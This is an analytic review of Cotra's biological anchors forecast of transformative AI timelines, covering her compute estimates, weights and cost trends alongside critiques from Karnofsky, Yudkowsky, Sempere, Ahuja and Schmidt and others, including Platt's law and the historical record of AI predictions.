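Cotra began by assigning a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI. Her reason was that machines had already matched some animal abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation it took to evolve them. AlphaStar's entire training run used the equivalent of less than a second of evolution. She could understand someone giving a 25% chance, instead of her 10%, that this much computation would not be enough, but not a 50% chance.

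Cotra gave an 80% chance that a long-horizon network, or something that needs less compute, would be enough for transformative AI. She then divided that 80% among the five anchors it covers.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
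| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

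Epoch AI's widely used summary differs slightly. It has 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, with medians of 10³² and 10³⁷.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight because every model so far had needed far more examples than a person does. She preferred medium horizons because she thought the shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but were less likely to reduce it by five or six.

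These weights are subjective, as she told Filan, and most of the criticism she had received was about them. She could see how someone might give a one-third chance, rather than her 80%, that a long-horizon network or something needing less compute would be enough. Training would then more likely than not take as much compute as the evolution anchor predicts, or more than any of the anchors predict.

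### When somebody could afford the training

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the median training compute for medium horizons would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Karnofsky gives a rough figure of "a million trillion dollars", far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to make this much compute affordable.

**The price of computation** would halve about every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. She guessed that it would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. It had fallen by twelve over the previous 75 years, and she supposed that the next 80 would bring half as much progress.

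**Algorithmic progress** would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. She relied on the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson also used and an older report by Katja Grace covering six areas, such as games and factoring large numbers. She gave the anchors that required less compute less room for improvement, because she assumed they were already closer to the best possible methods.

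**Spending** on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, until it hit a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Some critics told her the ceiling was absurdly high, while others told her it would be rational to spend far more on a technology this valuable.

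*Effective compute* is the compute somebody can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It equals the amount that the same training would have needed with 2020 methods. If the price of computation and the compute requirement both halve every 2.5 years from 2020, then in 2035 a dollar buys 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and algorithms are 64 times as efficient as in 2020. Spending has by then doubled five times since 2025, to $32 billion, so the largest run uses 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its effective compute is 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, just above the short-horizon median.

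The next table extends this calculation to the other anchors, assuming that American GDP grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020 and that progress in hardware and algorithms does not slow down.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Year it becomes affordable | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2027 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2035 | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2041 | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 | 65% |
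| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2058 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2070 | 90% |

In this simplified version, the total passes 50% in 2044, eight years before the median in Cotra's model. She assumed progress would gradually slow, which makes the dates later. She also spread each anchor's probability over many orders of magnitude instead of placing it all at the median.

The table shows how far an error shifts the forecast date. Effective compute grows tenfold about every two and a half years while spending is rising, and about every four years once spending reaches its ceiling. If the horizon is 1,000 times longer than expected, the date is roughly 8 to 12 years later. A tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s changes the training compute by a factor of 63 and shifts the date by 5 to 7 years.

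A developer that can afford a training run may still be unable to finish it soon. Filan asked whether a run of 10³⁰ FLOP might take decades. Cotra thought that most wouldn't, because developers can often process about 100,000 data points at once and adjust the model only 1,000 times. That works well for short horizons. But if each data point lasts a subjective year, 1,000 adjustments in sequence take 1,000 years at human speed, so the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person. Cotra was unsure whether this would be possible for the longest horizons, and she did not account for the delay in her dates.

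### The results, and how much of them is judgement

Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded its median of 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Cotra's own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's. She thought the model overstated the chance of TAI in the next few years, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way. For dates more than 50 years off, she thought it understated the chance, because researchers would probably have found routes to TAI that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

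Researchers had measured some of the inputs, at least roughly, including the past fall in the price of computation, the gains on ImageNet, the amount of data that language models of different sizes need, and the length of the genome. They had also measured the synapse counts and firing rates behind the brain estimate, but not the number of FLOP per spike. Cotra or her advisers used their own judgment to set the rest: how much larger than a brain the model must be, the factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor, the horizon lengths, the weights, future spending, and the points at which progress levels off.

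Cotra told Filan that her estimate of algorithmic progress was "probably the worst of the three non-anchor estimates", the others being hardware prices and spending. She had two sources for how fast algorithms improve but almost no evidence for the limits on that improvement, which she said she had "basically made up". The limits matter less for the near future because they take effect only after about 2060.

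Filan raised a deeper difficulty with algorithmic progress, and Cotra conceded that her argument is "kind of timeless". Someone in 1960 could have made much the same estimate of the brain's computation and of the data a network needs, and would have called the result the requirement with 1960 methods. Cotra calls it the requirement with 2020 methods, although algorithms improved a great deal in between. She tried to allow for this by making her distribution for the model's size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference, but this does not protect the forecast against an error of several decades.

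When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". One commenter there thought the structure was the main achievement, and compared it to a climate model in a field that had relied on extrapolating trends or polling experts. The commenter argued that the framework requires few assumptions. Someone who thinks data is scarcer than compute, for instance, can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one in data collection. This flexibility makes the framework useful for locating disagreements, but the more inputs a forecaster replaces in this way, the less the resulting date depends on biology.

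Some of the judgements change the answer less than one might expect. Cotra tried weighting all the anchors equally, and then using only the three neural network anchors, also weighted equally. In both cases the median and the chance of TAI within 30 years stayed close to her own estimates. Raising the spending ceiling to 10% of GDP mostly affects the later decades.

The near-term probabilities are less stable, and they mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether TAI had a substantial chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Weighting the anchors equally gives a quite different chance of TAI within five or ten years, partly because it more than triples the weight on the lifetime anchor. Spending inputs matter too. When Cotra raised the initial willingness to spend in her spreadsheet from $1 billion to $100 billion during the interview, the chance of TAI within five years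 rose from 3% to 10%. When she made spending double every year instead of every two and a half years, the chance by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%.

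## The case for using the anchors as a soft upper bound

Cotra's model estimates when TAI could be built by training a single enormous model by trial and error on very long tasks. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build it that way. He thinks it more likely that narrow AI systems will spread through the economy, attracting money and supplying data for broader ones, until some combination of them automates enough research to be transformative.

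He still finds the brute-force date useful as a *soft upper bound*, meaning that TAI will probably arrive by then, though it may arrive later. Once somebody can afford to train TAI by brute force, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. Similarly, if a friend sets out on foot for a village three hours away, you can expect her within about three hours, even if you think she will probably catch a bus.

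### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a large enough model with methods close to those of 2020 would produce TAI.
2. The training would take no more than some stated amount of compute, such as the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP.
3. Somebody will be able to afford that much effective compute by a certain year.
4. By then, developers will also have the data and the training environments they need.
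5. Therefore TAI will probably exist by that year, whether it came by this route or a cheaper one.

The case for a soft upper bound depends mostly on the claim that the training would work at all. This training is a *local search*, in which developers repeatedly make small changes to a model's parameters that improve its performance. If no amount of local search can produce TAI, the date when people can afford the training is no guide to when TAI will arrive.

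In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt quote Cotra's cautious statement of this premise. She claimed only that researchers with unlimited data, and with compute somewhere between the lifetime and evolution anchors, could probably work out how to train a transformative model within a few years of trying. She added that her model would not be useful to anyone who gave this a small probability. She put the probability that the evolution anchor's compute would be enough at 90%. Using 45% instead would roughly halve the model's 78% chance of TAI by 2100, to 39%, before adding anything for other routes.

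The premise about data is also open to doubt. Karnofsky concedes that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Developers have to give a model a huge number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively hard to arrange, and trial and error may never be enough for some tasks. He answers that people will have a long time to solve these problems. When he wrote in 2021, 2060 was about as far in the future as the launch of the Apple IIe computer was in the past. He also argues that once compute is plentiful, companies will have strong incentives to remove the other obstacles. This answer is reasonable for 2060 or 2100, but not for a date ten years away.

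### How Cotra reads her own result

Taken strictly, the argument implies that the model's probabilities are too low, since they cover only one route and any other route adds to the total. Cotra accepted this reasoning in her report but thought other errors might offset the underestimate. She expected the model's probabilities to be too low only for distant dates, and too high for the next few years, when data collection and reliability testing could lag behind compute.

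Cotra decided to treat the output as a "rough central estimate", neither conservative nor aggressive. She admitted that she had reached this judgement by combining many considerations that a more careful analysis would handle separately. Some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were on the low side. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the results had been close to her overall view in 2020, because other ways of approaching the question gave her little reason to depart from them.

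If 2052 is a soft upper bound, TAI will probably arrive before then, whereas a central estimate of 2052 means TAI is as likely to arrive later as earlier. Someone who accepts the bounding argument but still treats 2052 as central must believe that obstacles outside the model will delay TAI about as much as routes needing less compute will bring it forward. Cotra did not estimate either effect separately. She told Filan that she thought the uncertainty from outside the model was considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty inside it, where the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She had most confidence in the median, which fits her view that the model errs in opposite directions for near and distant dates, so its errors should be smallest somewhere in between.

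### The environment that brains evolved in

The evolution anchor is the most conservative of the six, so it matters most to the upper bound. It assumes that human designers should be able to use computation at least as well as natural selection did. Sempere objected that the anchor includes the computation animals' brains performed but not the computation needed to simulate their surroundings, which rerunning evolution on a computer would also require.

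Cotra considered the computation needed to run the model's environment and left it out. She thought that running the model would probably take more computation than running its environment, even in a rich simulated world. Her evidence was that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves.

The size of the omission depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Sempere compared two existing simulations, the video game Minecraft, which needs a machine capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, which ran on a machine capable of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these machines for the whole of evolution would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total.

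But one Minecraft world is too small for the 10²¹ worms in Cotra's estimate. If every worm needed its own Minecraft machine, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times her total. A blogger called Meandering Moose assumed that the simulation would have to include every atom and got 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this figure includes an unexplained factor of a million.

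As a compromise, a reader of Sempere's post suggested adding 40% for the environment to the 10²⁵ FLOP/s that the brains in Cotra's estimate perform in total. The addition would hardly matter in an estimate this rough. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to nearly 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10 m by 10 m square, which is more than it takes to run Minecraft. Sempere was not sure that anyone could divide up the world like this, because things move from one square to another.

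Simulating the environment could also become a larger share of the total computation over time. Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the evolution anchor's requirement from 10⁴¹ FLOP to about 10³⁶ by 2100, but better training methods wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate an ocean. If the environment always took 10⁴⁰ FLOP, it would add only a tenth to the anchor's requirement in 2020, but by 2100 it would take 10,000 times as much computation as everything else.

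### A re-estimate from the Earth's energy

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Sempere's figures. They spent about 20 hours on the problem, mostly trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, before giving up and turning to a method proposed by Ege Erdil. His method treats the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year.

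At the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, this would be enough to erase 10⁴⁷ bits a year if the Earth were as cold as outer space. Erdil then cut the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because the Earth is much warmer than that, real systems use far more energy than the limit, one FLOP takes many erasures, and most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution. His estimate was therefore 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

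Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human. They measured this by dividing the brain's FLOP/s either by the power the brain uses or by the power the whole body gets from food. They reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth did less computation than the average joule in a person, so either measure should give an upper bound.

| Method | Upper bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) |
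|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 6 × 10⁴¹ |
| Energy used by the brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 9 × 10³⁷ |
| Energy in a person's food | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁷ |

They proposed the lowest of the upper bounds, 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is a fifth of Cotra's estimate. Using this bound would bring the date forward by only about three years, at the rate effective compute grows in her model once spending reaches its ceiling.

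The closeness of the two results only weakly supports Cotra's figure. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would be enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Reducing that to 6 × 10⁴⁰ takes further discounts of more than six orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on how much of the Earth's energy one thinks was irrelevant. Ahuja and Schmidt also published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

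The re-estimate also does not resolve Sempere's objection. The energy in a breaking wave has little to do with the computation needed to simulate one, and Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that their method probably omits the computation needed to simulate the environment.

Evolution may also have been lucky. People can only look back on an evolutionary history that produced people, however rare such histories are. If only one in a million planets with a history like Earth's produces intelligence, repeating the process should take about a million attempts, which would raise the anchor to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Erdil thought a correction for luck could be this large, but he also gave a reason not to correct for luck at all. Under the model he used, the last of the very improbable steps should have happened about 300 million years ago, but he thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared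 within the past 10 million years.

In the simplified version of Cotra's forecast, where progress doesn't slow down, the evolution anchor becomes affordable in 2070. Raising the anchor to 10⁴⁵ FLOP delays that date to about 2086, and raising it to 10⁴⁷ FLOP delays it to about 2094. With the slowdown she expected, either amount of compute could remain unaffordable for the rest of this century.

These delays would barely change Cotra's overall forecast. Used alone, the evolution anchor gives about a 50% chance of TAI this century, but she gave it a weight of only 10%, so it contributes about five percentage points to her 78% forecast for 2100. The delays matter far more to a sceptic who distrusts the other anchors and grants only that evolution once produced intelligence, because the evolution anchor was their only reason to expect TAI this century.

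### Would a larger model keep improving?

Yudkowsky challenged the premise that training a brain-sized model would produce transformative AI. He suspected that if researchers scaled GPT-3's exact architecture to the size of a brain and trained it with the methods of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He guessed that it would behave like GPT-4, "but not much better". If so, Cotra had estimated the compute needed to train a model that would not be transformative.

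Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to work either, but thought something not too far from it was a strong contender, especially with decades to develop new methods and training environments. This makes the premise easier to believe but also vaguer, because Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, not later ones.

The models built since then support Karnofsky's view. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, have mostly held, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. It also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. Progress continued after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and by 2026 the best systems had gone well beyond tasks that take seconds and were approaching those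 that take a day.

Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact conjecture, however, because developers changed their methods as they built larger models. Around 2024 they began to let models do much more computation while working out an answer, and the length of the tasks that models could complete started to grow faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this change as too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Someone who disagrees could say that the original methods did have to be supplemented. Continued improvement makes it more likely that training of this kind can reach TAI, but does not prove it.

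GPT-4 also gives a sense of how loose the bound is. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is two seconds of evolution by Cotra's count. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take the evolution anchor seriously when a model trained with so little computation is already so capable. This is a good reason not to use 10⁴¹ FLOP as a best guess. It isn't a reason to reject the figure as an upper bound, although a bound that is far too high is not very informative.

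### What the bound can rule out

Karnofsky uses the anchors, together with informal judgement about what they omit, to decide which probabilities he could find reasonable in someone else.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50%, after a deliberate reduction | 25% | 75% |
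| 2100 | Two-thirds | One-third | 90% |

The limits are his own judgements, but a good argument supports the lower one for 2100. A sceptic who gives TAI less than a 5% chance of arriving this century, but accepts Cotra's other inputs, has to be about 94% sure that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. If she is less sure than that, she has to expect computing to stop getting cheaper, or some other obstacle to hold out for most of a century. Any of these could be true, but she needs evidence for at least one of them to be confident that TAI won't arrive this century.

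The anchors are much less help in choosing between decades. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists three figures from Cotra's report for the chance of TAI by 2036: 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% as a best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. An upper bound also gives no reason to doubt an earlier date. If TAI arrives in 2030, 2052 will have been correct as an upper bound, though 22 years off as a central estimate. Karnofsky said the anchors should not change the minds of people who expect TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. His own median was about 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same report and arrived at 15 years or less.

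## The case that biological comparisons cannot time AI

The bounding argument rests on the assumption that the computation in a brain, or in the whole of evolution, has some bearing on how much engineers will need. Yudkowsky rejects this assumption in his December 2021 essay on biological forecasts, arguing that such figures can't predict when AI will arrive, either as central estimates or as bounds. He wrote most of the essay as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so he invented their replies. Karnofsky and others responded to him later.

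Yudkowsky puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claims to know when something new will happen, whether they predict an early date or a late one. People foresaw nuclear weapons and powered flight but not when they would come, and two years beforehand some thought they were 50 years away. He thinks people can predict that human-level AI will come eventually, because brains show that it is possible and researchers keep making progress.

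### What the date depends on

In Yudkowsky's account, three things determine when human-level AI arrives:

- The hardware available, which grows steadily and is easy to graph.
- Knowledge of how to build minds, which also grows, but which nobody knows how to measure.
- The hardware that AI would require at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

As developers learn more about how to build AI, they need less hardware to do it. Meanwhile, the supply of hardware grows, and AI arrives when there is enough. One can be confident that this will happen without knowing when.

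Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest run grows tenfold every four years. Suppose also that researchers would need 10³¹ FLOP to build human-level AI with today's knowledge. If new knowledge cuts that requirement tenfold every 12 years, training runs will be large enough in 18 years. If it cuts the requirement tenfold every four years, they will be large enough in 12. If today's requirement is 10³⁷ FLOP instead, the same two rates give 36 and 24 years. Even a forecaster who knows the hardware trend perfectly could therefore get answers ranging from 12 to 36 years.

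Biology doesn't provide either of the missing numbers. The brain is one example of how much computation a general intelligence uses, and natural selection built it by methods quite unlike an engineer's. That amount of computation doesn't correspond to any level of human knowledge. Yudkowsky compares Moravec's careful work on the retina to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it's easier to see there.

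Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that evolution is stupid, so people with as much computation as a brain should soon work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching a spider's agility and eyesight.

Cotra could explain the spider by the large amount of compute that training requires, which nobody in 1988 had used. Yudkowsky thinks the need for so much training seems obvious only to people who have grown up with deep learning. In 1988, programmers wrote chess programs that played with little or no training. Even in 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 models, because there was no standard way to get better results from much more compute. Moravec could not have known that training would come to require most of the compute. Yudkowsky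 argues that Cotra similarly can't know that the first successful design will have the properties her model measures, such as a number of parameters.

Karnofsky thinks a change of method that large is possible but that nobody should confidently expect one by 2040. When he replied, deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly ten years. He suspects that methods changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. Deep learning has remained the main source of breakthroughs since his reply, which favours Karnofsky's view but doesn't refute Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had allowed that if AI arrived before about 2030, it might come from something close to existing methods. He said Cotra's forecast would then have been wrong for another reason.

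### Is computation different from energy?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AI should need about as much of a resource as a brain does, it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Nobody forecasts AI this way, and Yudkowsky concludes that the argument from comparable resources *proves too much*, meaning that if it were valid, it would also prove things that are plainly false.

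He says people can see that the energy comparison is silly because they know something about how food powers neurons and how electricity powers chips. They know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. He argues that this ignorance is no reason to think the two are alike. He expects that anyone who learned the details would find their uses of computation as different as their uses of energy, so people should already discount the computation comparison.

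*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, offers a similar example. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the Moon travels through space, and he wrongly believes it is about 350 kilometres across. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years, so he predicts spaceships in 2052, when ships will be as big as the Moon. His mistake is assuming that building bigger ships brings people closer to building one that can leave the Earth. The reviewer chose the numbers so that the date would match Cotra's median.

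Computation is a better measure than watts or metres in this respect, because AI systems improve as developers use more of it. Karnofsky says he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had improved systematically with power use, had shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect, and were starting to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks computation has properties like these.

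Computing speed also differs from power consumption because one digital computer can run another's program, given enough time and memory. If a brain's abilities come from the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then some program would give those abilities to a machine with that speed and enough memory. The same isn't true of the brain's 20 watts, because an inefficient machine might do very little with 20 watts, however good its program.

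These points show that computation matters, but not that engineers will need as much of it as a brain uses. People might take centuries to find the right program, or they might first find one that needs much less computation. Karnofsky also claims that engineers should be able to use computation about as efficiently as the brain does, or at least that they are more likely to do this than to match its use of power.

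The reviewer found some support for this in Christiano's comparison of natural and artificial designs, in which the natural ones are usually better by a few orders of magnitude. A forecaster could add a gap of that size to the error bars, but the gap changes over time. Solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's equivalent a few decades ago, and the reviewer thinks it may be better a few decades from now. If the efficiency of AI changes in the same way, a forecaster needs to know how fast. That rate is part of Yudkowsky's account, but nobody can graph it.

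### Error bars around the wrong number

Yudkowsky thinks combining six anchors, as Cotra did, could make matters worse, because readers trust a long report with many alternative calculations more.

He illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true and the minimum were now 200, the cleverest people, with an IQ of 190, could destroy the world in 15 years. But an analyst who announced that date would have no basis for the 200, so the date would be worthless. Guessing the minimum in several other ways, with generous margins around each guess, would not improve the date.

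Cotra's anchors differ in many ways, but they all assume that the computation needed to train transformative AI is related to some quantity found in nature. If that assumption is false, averaging the anchors won't remove the error, because they all share it.

Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy asks where else a forecaster could get a probability distribution. Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who makes plans implicitly uses one, and only asks people to admit that such probabilities are intuitive and not to expect them to be very good. Cotra might agree, since she called her own weights subjective. Her distribution for the compute requirement is also so wide that it may well include the true figure, even if biology gave her no good reason to choose that range.

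One response to Yudkowsky's objection is to drop the biology and keep the rest of Cotra's model. In the comments on his essay, Daniel Kokotajlo said he replaces the six anchors with his own distribution for the compute requirement, which the anchors inform but don't determine. Adam Shimi replied that Kokotajlo still has to know how much compute AI will take, which Yudkowsky says nobody can estimate. Another commenter, davidad, thought Cotra's distribution would make a good prior for people who have no model of their own, and that it could persuade those who expect AI after 2100 to consider earlier dates.

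### Whether old methods scale

In Cotra's model, better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky tested this by applying it to the past. DeepMind's AlphaGo was playing Go at a professional level by 2016. At that rate, somebody with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match it with 8 to 16 times as much computing power.

His second example concerns the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier techniques alone should have been enough to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Yudkowsky finds both claims incredible. In 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. He left Open Philanthropy's explanation blank in the dialogue because he couldn't predict what it would be.

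Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and to Yudkowsky's institute, wrote the most popular reply. He said that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the human labour spent on AI has grown by only a few. More compute also leads to better software, because researchers can run more experiments and because some algorithms are only worth using on large machines. Shulman would base a forecast on compute, labour and time, but would give compute the most attention because it has changed the most.

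Vanessa Kosoy objected that algorithms would keep improving even if the field's labour stayed constant, because labour determines how fast they improve. She also extended Yudkowsky's test by asking whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 however much hardware they had.

Mark Xu answered that more compute helps each algorithm within a certain range, and that the gains fall steeply beyond it. Within the old algorithm's range, a new one performs only somewhat better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of compute that the old one could not use. Xu therefore credits most of the progress to compute, even though new algorithms made the extra compute useful.

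Christiano used chess to compare hardware and software progress. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. He estimated that with modern software, a team could have won that year while spending about 50 times less on compute than Fritz's team did. With modern hardware, it could have spent over 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware progress mattered more. But software progress looks far more important for matching the programs of 2015, because the old programs could not play that well on any practical amount of hardware.

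This asymmetry is a problem for Cotra's discount. The ImageNet study she relied on measured how little compute new methods needed to reach a score that old methods had already reached, which is like asking how little compute a modern program would have needed to win in 1995. Her model needs the opposite comparison, because it states the requirement for TAI in terms of 2020 methods, which had not produced TAI. Kosoy asked Xu what such a figure even means. If 2020 methods stop improving before they reach TAI, no amount of compute would be enough, so there is no number to discount. Cotra gives a 10% probability to requirements beyond all her anchors, which covers this possibility, but someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's test would make it much larger.

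In Xu's model, old methods can stop scaling as long as researchers find new ones soon after the necessary hardware exists. Kosoy accepted that this could justify biological figures as upper bounds, provided that people can find every kind of algorithm that evolution can. But she saw no reason to expect performance to rise smoothly with compute across very different algorithms. She also couldn't see how Xu's model would justify the three neural network anchors, to which Cotra gives 65% of the weight, because those anchors assume that current methods will work at the scale of a brain.

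Charlie Steiner, another commenter, added that better software could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that this change is much harder to predict than improvements in hardware. Shulman's argument is still a good reason to follow the trend in compute closely, but a forecaster also has to decide how much compute is enough, and the argument gives no special reason to choose the amount in a brain.

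### Platt's law

Cotra's median of 2052 was 32 years away when she published it. Yudkowsky found this suspicious because of a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years away. The writer Vernor Vinge cited the rule in a 1993 speech whose abstract predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. If thirty years sounds reasonable, a forecaster who can adjust enough inputs may arrive at it without meaning to. Yudkowsky suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress was one such input.

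The main data on this come from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, and assigned a single date to each of the 95 that forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The most common forecasts were for 15 to 25 years ahead. Assigning the dates took some judgement, because Armstrong had to decide whether phrases like "during this century" gave an end date or a range, and he used the midpoint of a range (Armstrong, *AI timeline prediction data*).

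Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, rather than whether an expert had made it. Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by group.

| Who made the forecast | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
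|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The forecasts do cluster, but at less than thirty years, and nearly two-thirds of them fall outside the cluster. The people in the database are also not typical. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, shows that people who make public statements about AI predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The six forecasts made before 1980 also probably put AI fewer years away than later forecasts did, whereas under Platt's law the number of years should stay the same.

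Matthew Barnett plotted Platt's law on a chart of these forecasts and thought it fitted well enough for a law stated half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, expecting that a trend line fitted to the data would lie some way from Platt's and would have put Cotra's date more than 30 years ahead. Barnett ran an ordinary regression and found that Karnofsky was right.

Because extreme values can distort such a regression, Barnett also tried excluding forecasts of dates after 2100. The fit to Platt's law improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. He called this cutoff arbitrary, and it also biases the result, because it allows forecasts up to 140 years ahead from 1960 but only 90 years ahead from 2010. *Biological Anchors* considers a weaker version of the law, that the average forecast date gets about a year later every year. The reviewer thought this was roughly true since 1960 but not obviously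 true since 1980.

The suspicion about Cotra's inputs is harder to settle. When the reviewer replaced several of them, including the weights and the spending ceiling, with values that seemed more plausible, the median moved only to about 2065. Four of her six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 2052, though they could have read her report, and an earlier survey of 352 AI experts had a median of 2062. These forecasts may agree because everyone was close to the truth or because everyone was drawn to the same reasonable-sounding range. But some people who used Cotra's report ended up outside that range, including acquaintances of Karnofsky whose medians were much earlier.

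Even a perfect fit to Platt's law would not prove that forecasters are biased. Someone who gives AI a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing that changes this estimate, will always put the median arrival date 30 years away. The fit would then show only that people had learned very little about timing over several decades, which is much of what Yudkowsky claims.

### The record of earlier biological forecasts

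Yudkowsky calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works" in his subtitle. Karnofsky answers that Moravec's forecast was good for its time, even if Moravec predicted strong AI between 2010 and 2020, as Yudkowsky says. Karnofsky finds the forecast impressive compared with the usual attitude, which he says is that human-level AI is nowhere close and not worth thinking about.

Moravec's forecast looks poor if AI arrives around 2060, Karnofsky's own median, because it would then have been at least 40 years early while looking only 22 to 32 years ahead. If AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, roughly when Karnofsky thinks Yudkowsky expects it, the forecast looks much better. If Moravec meant 2010 only as a date for hardware and expected machines to surpass people by 2038, it has not yet failed. Nor has Kurzweil's prediction, quoted by Armstrong and Sotala, that a computer will pass the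 Turing test by 2029. The claim that timing AI by biological comparison "never works" therefore rests on very few completed cases.

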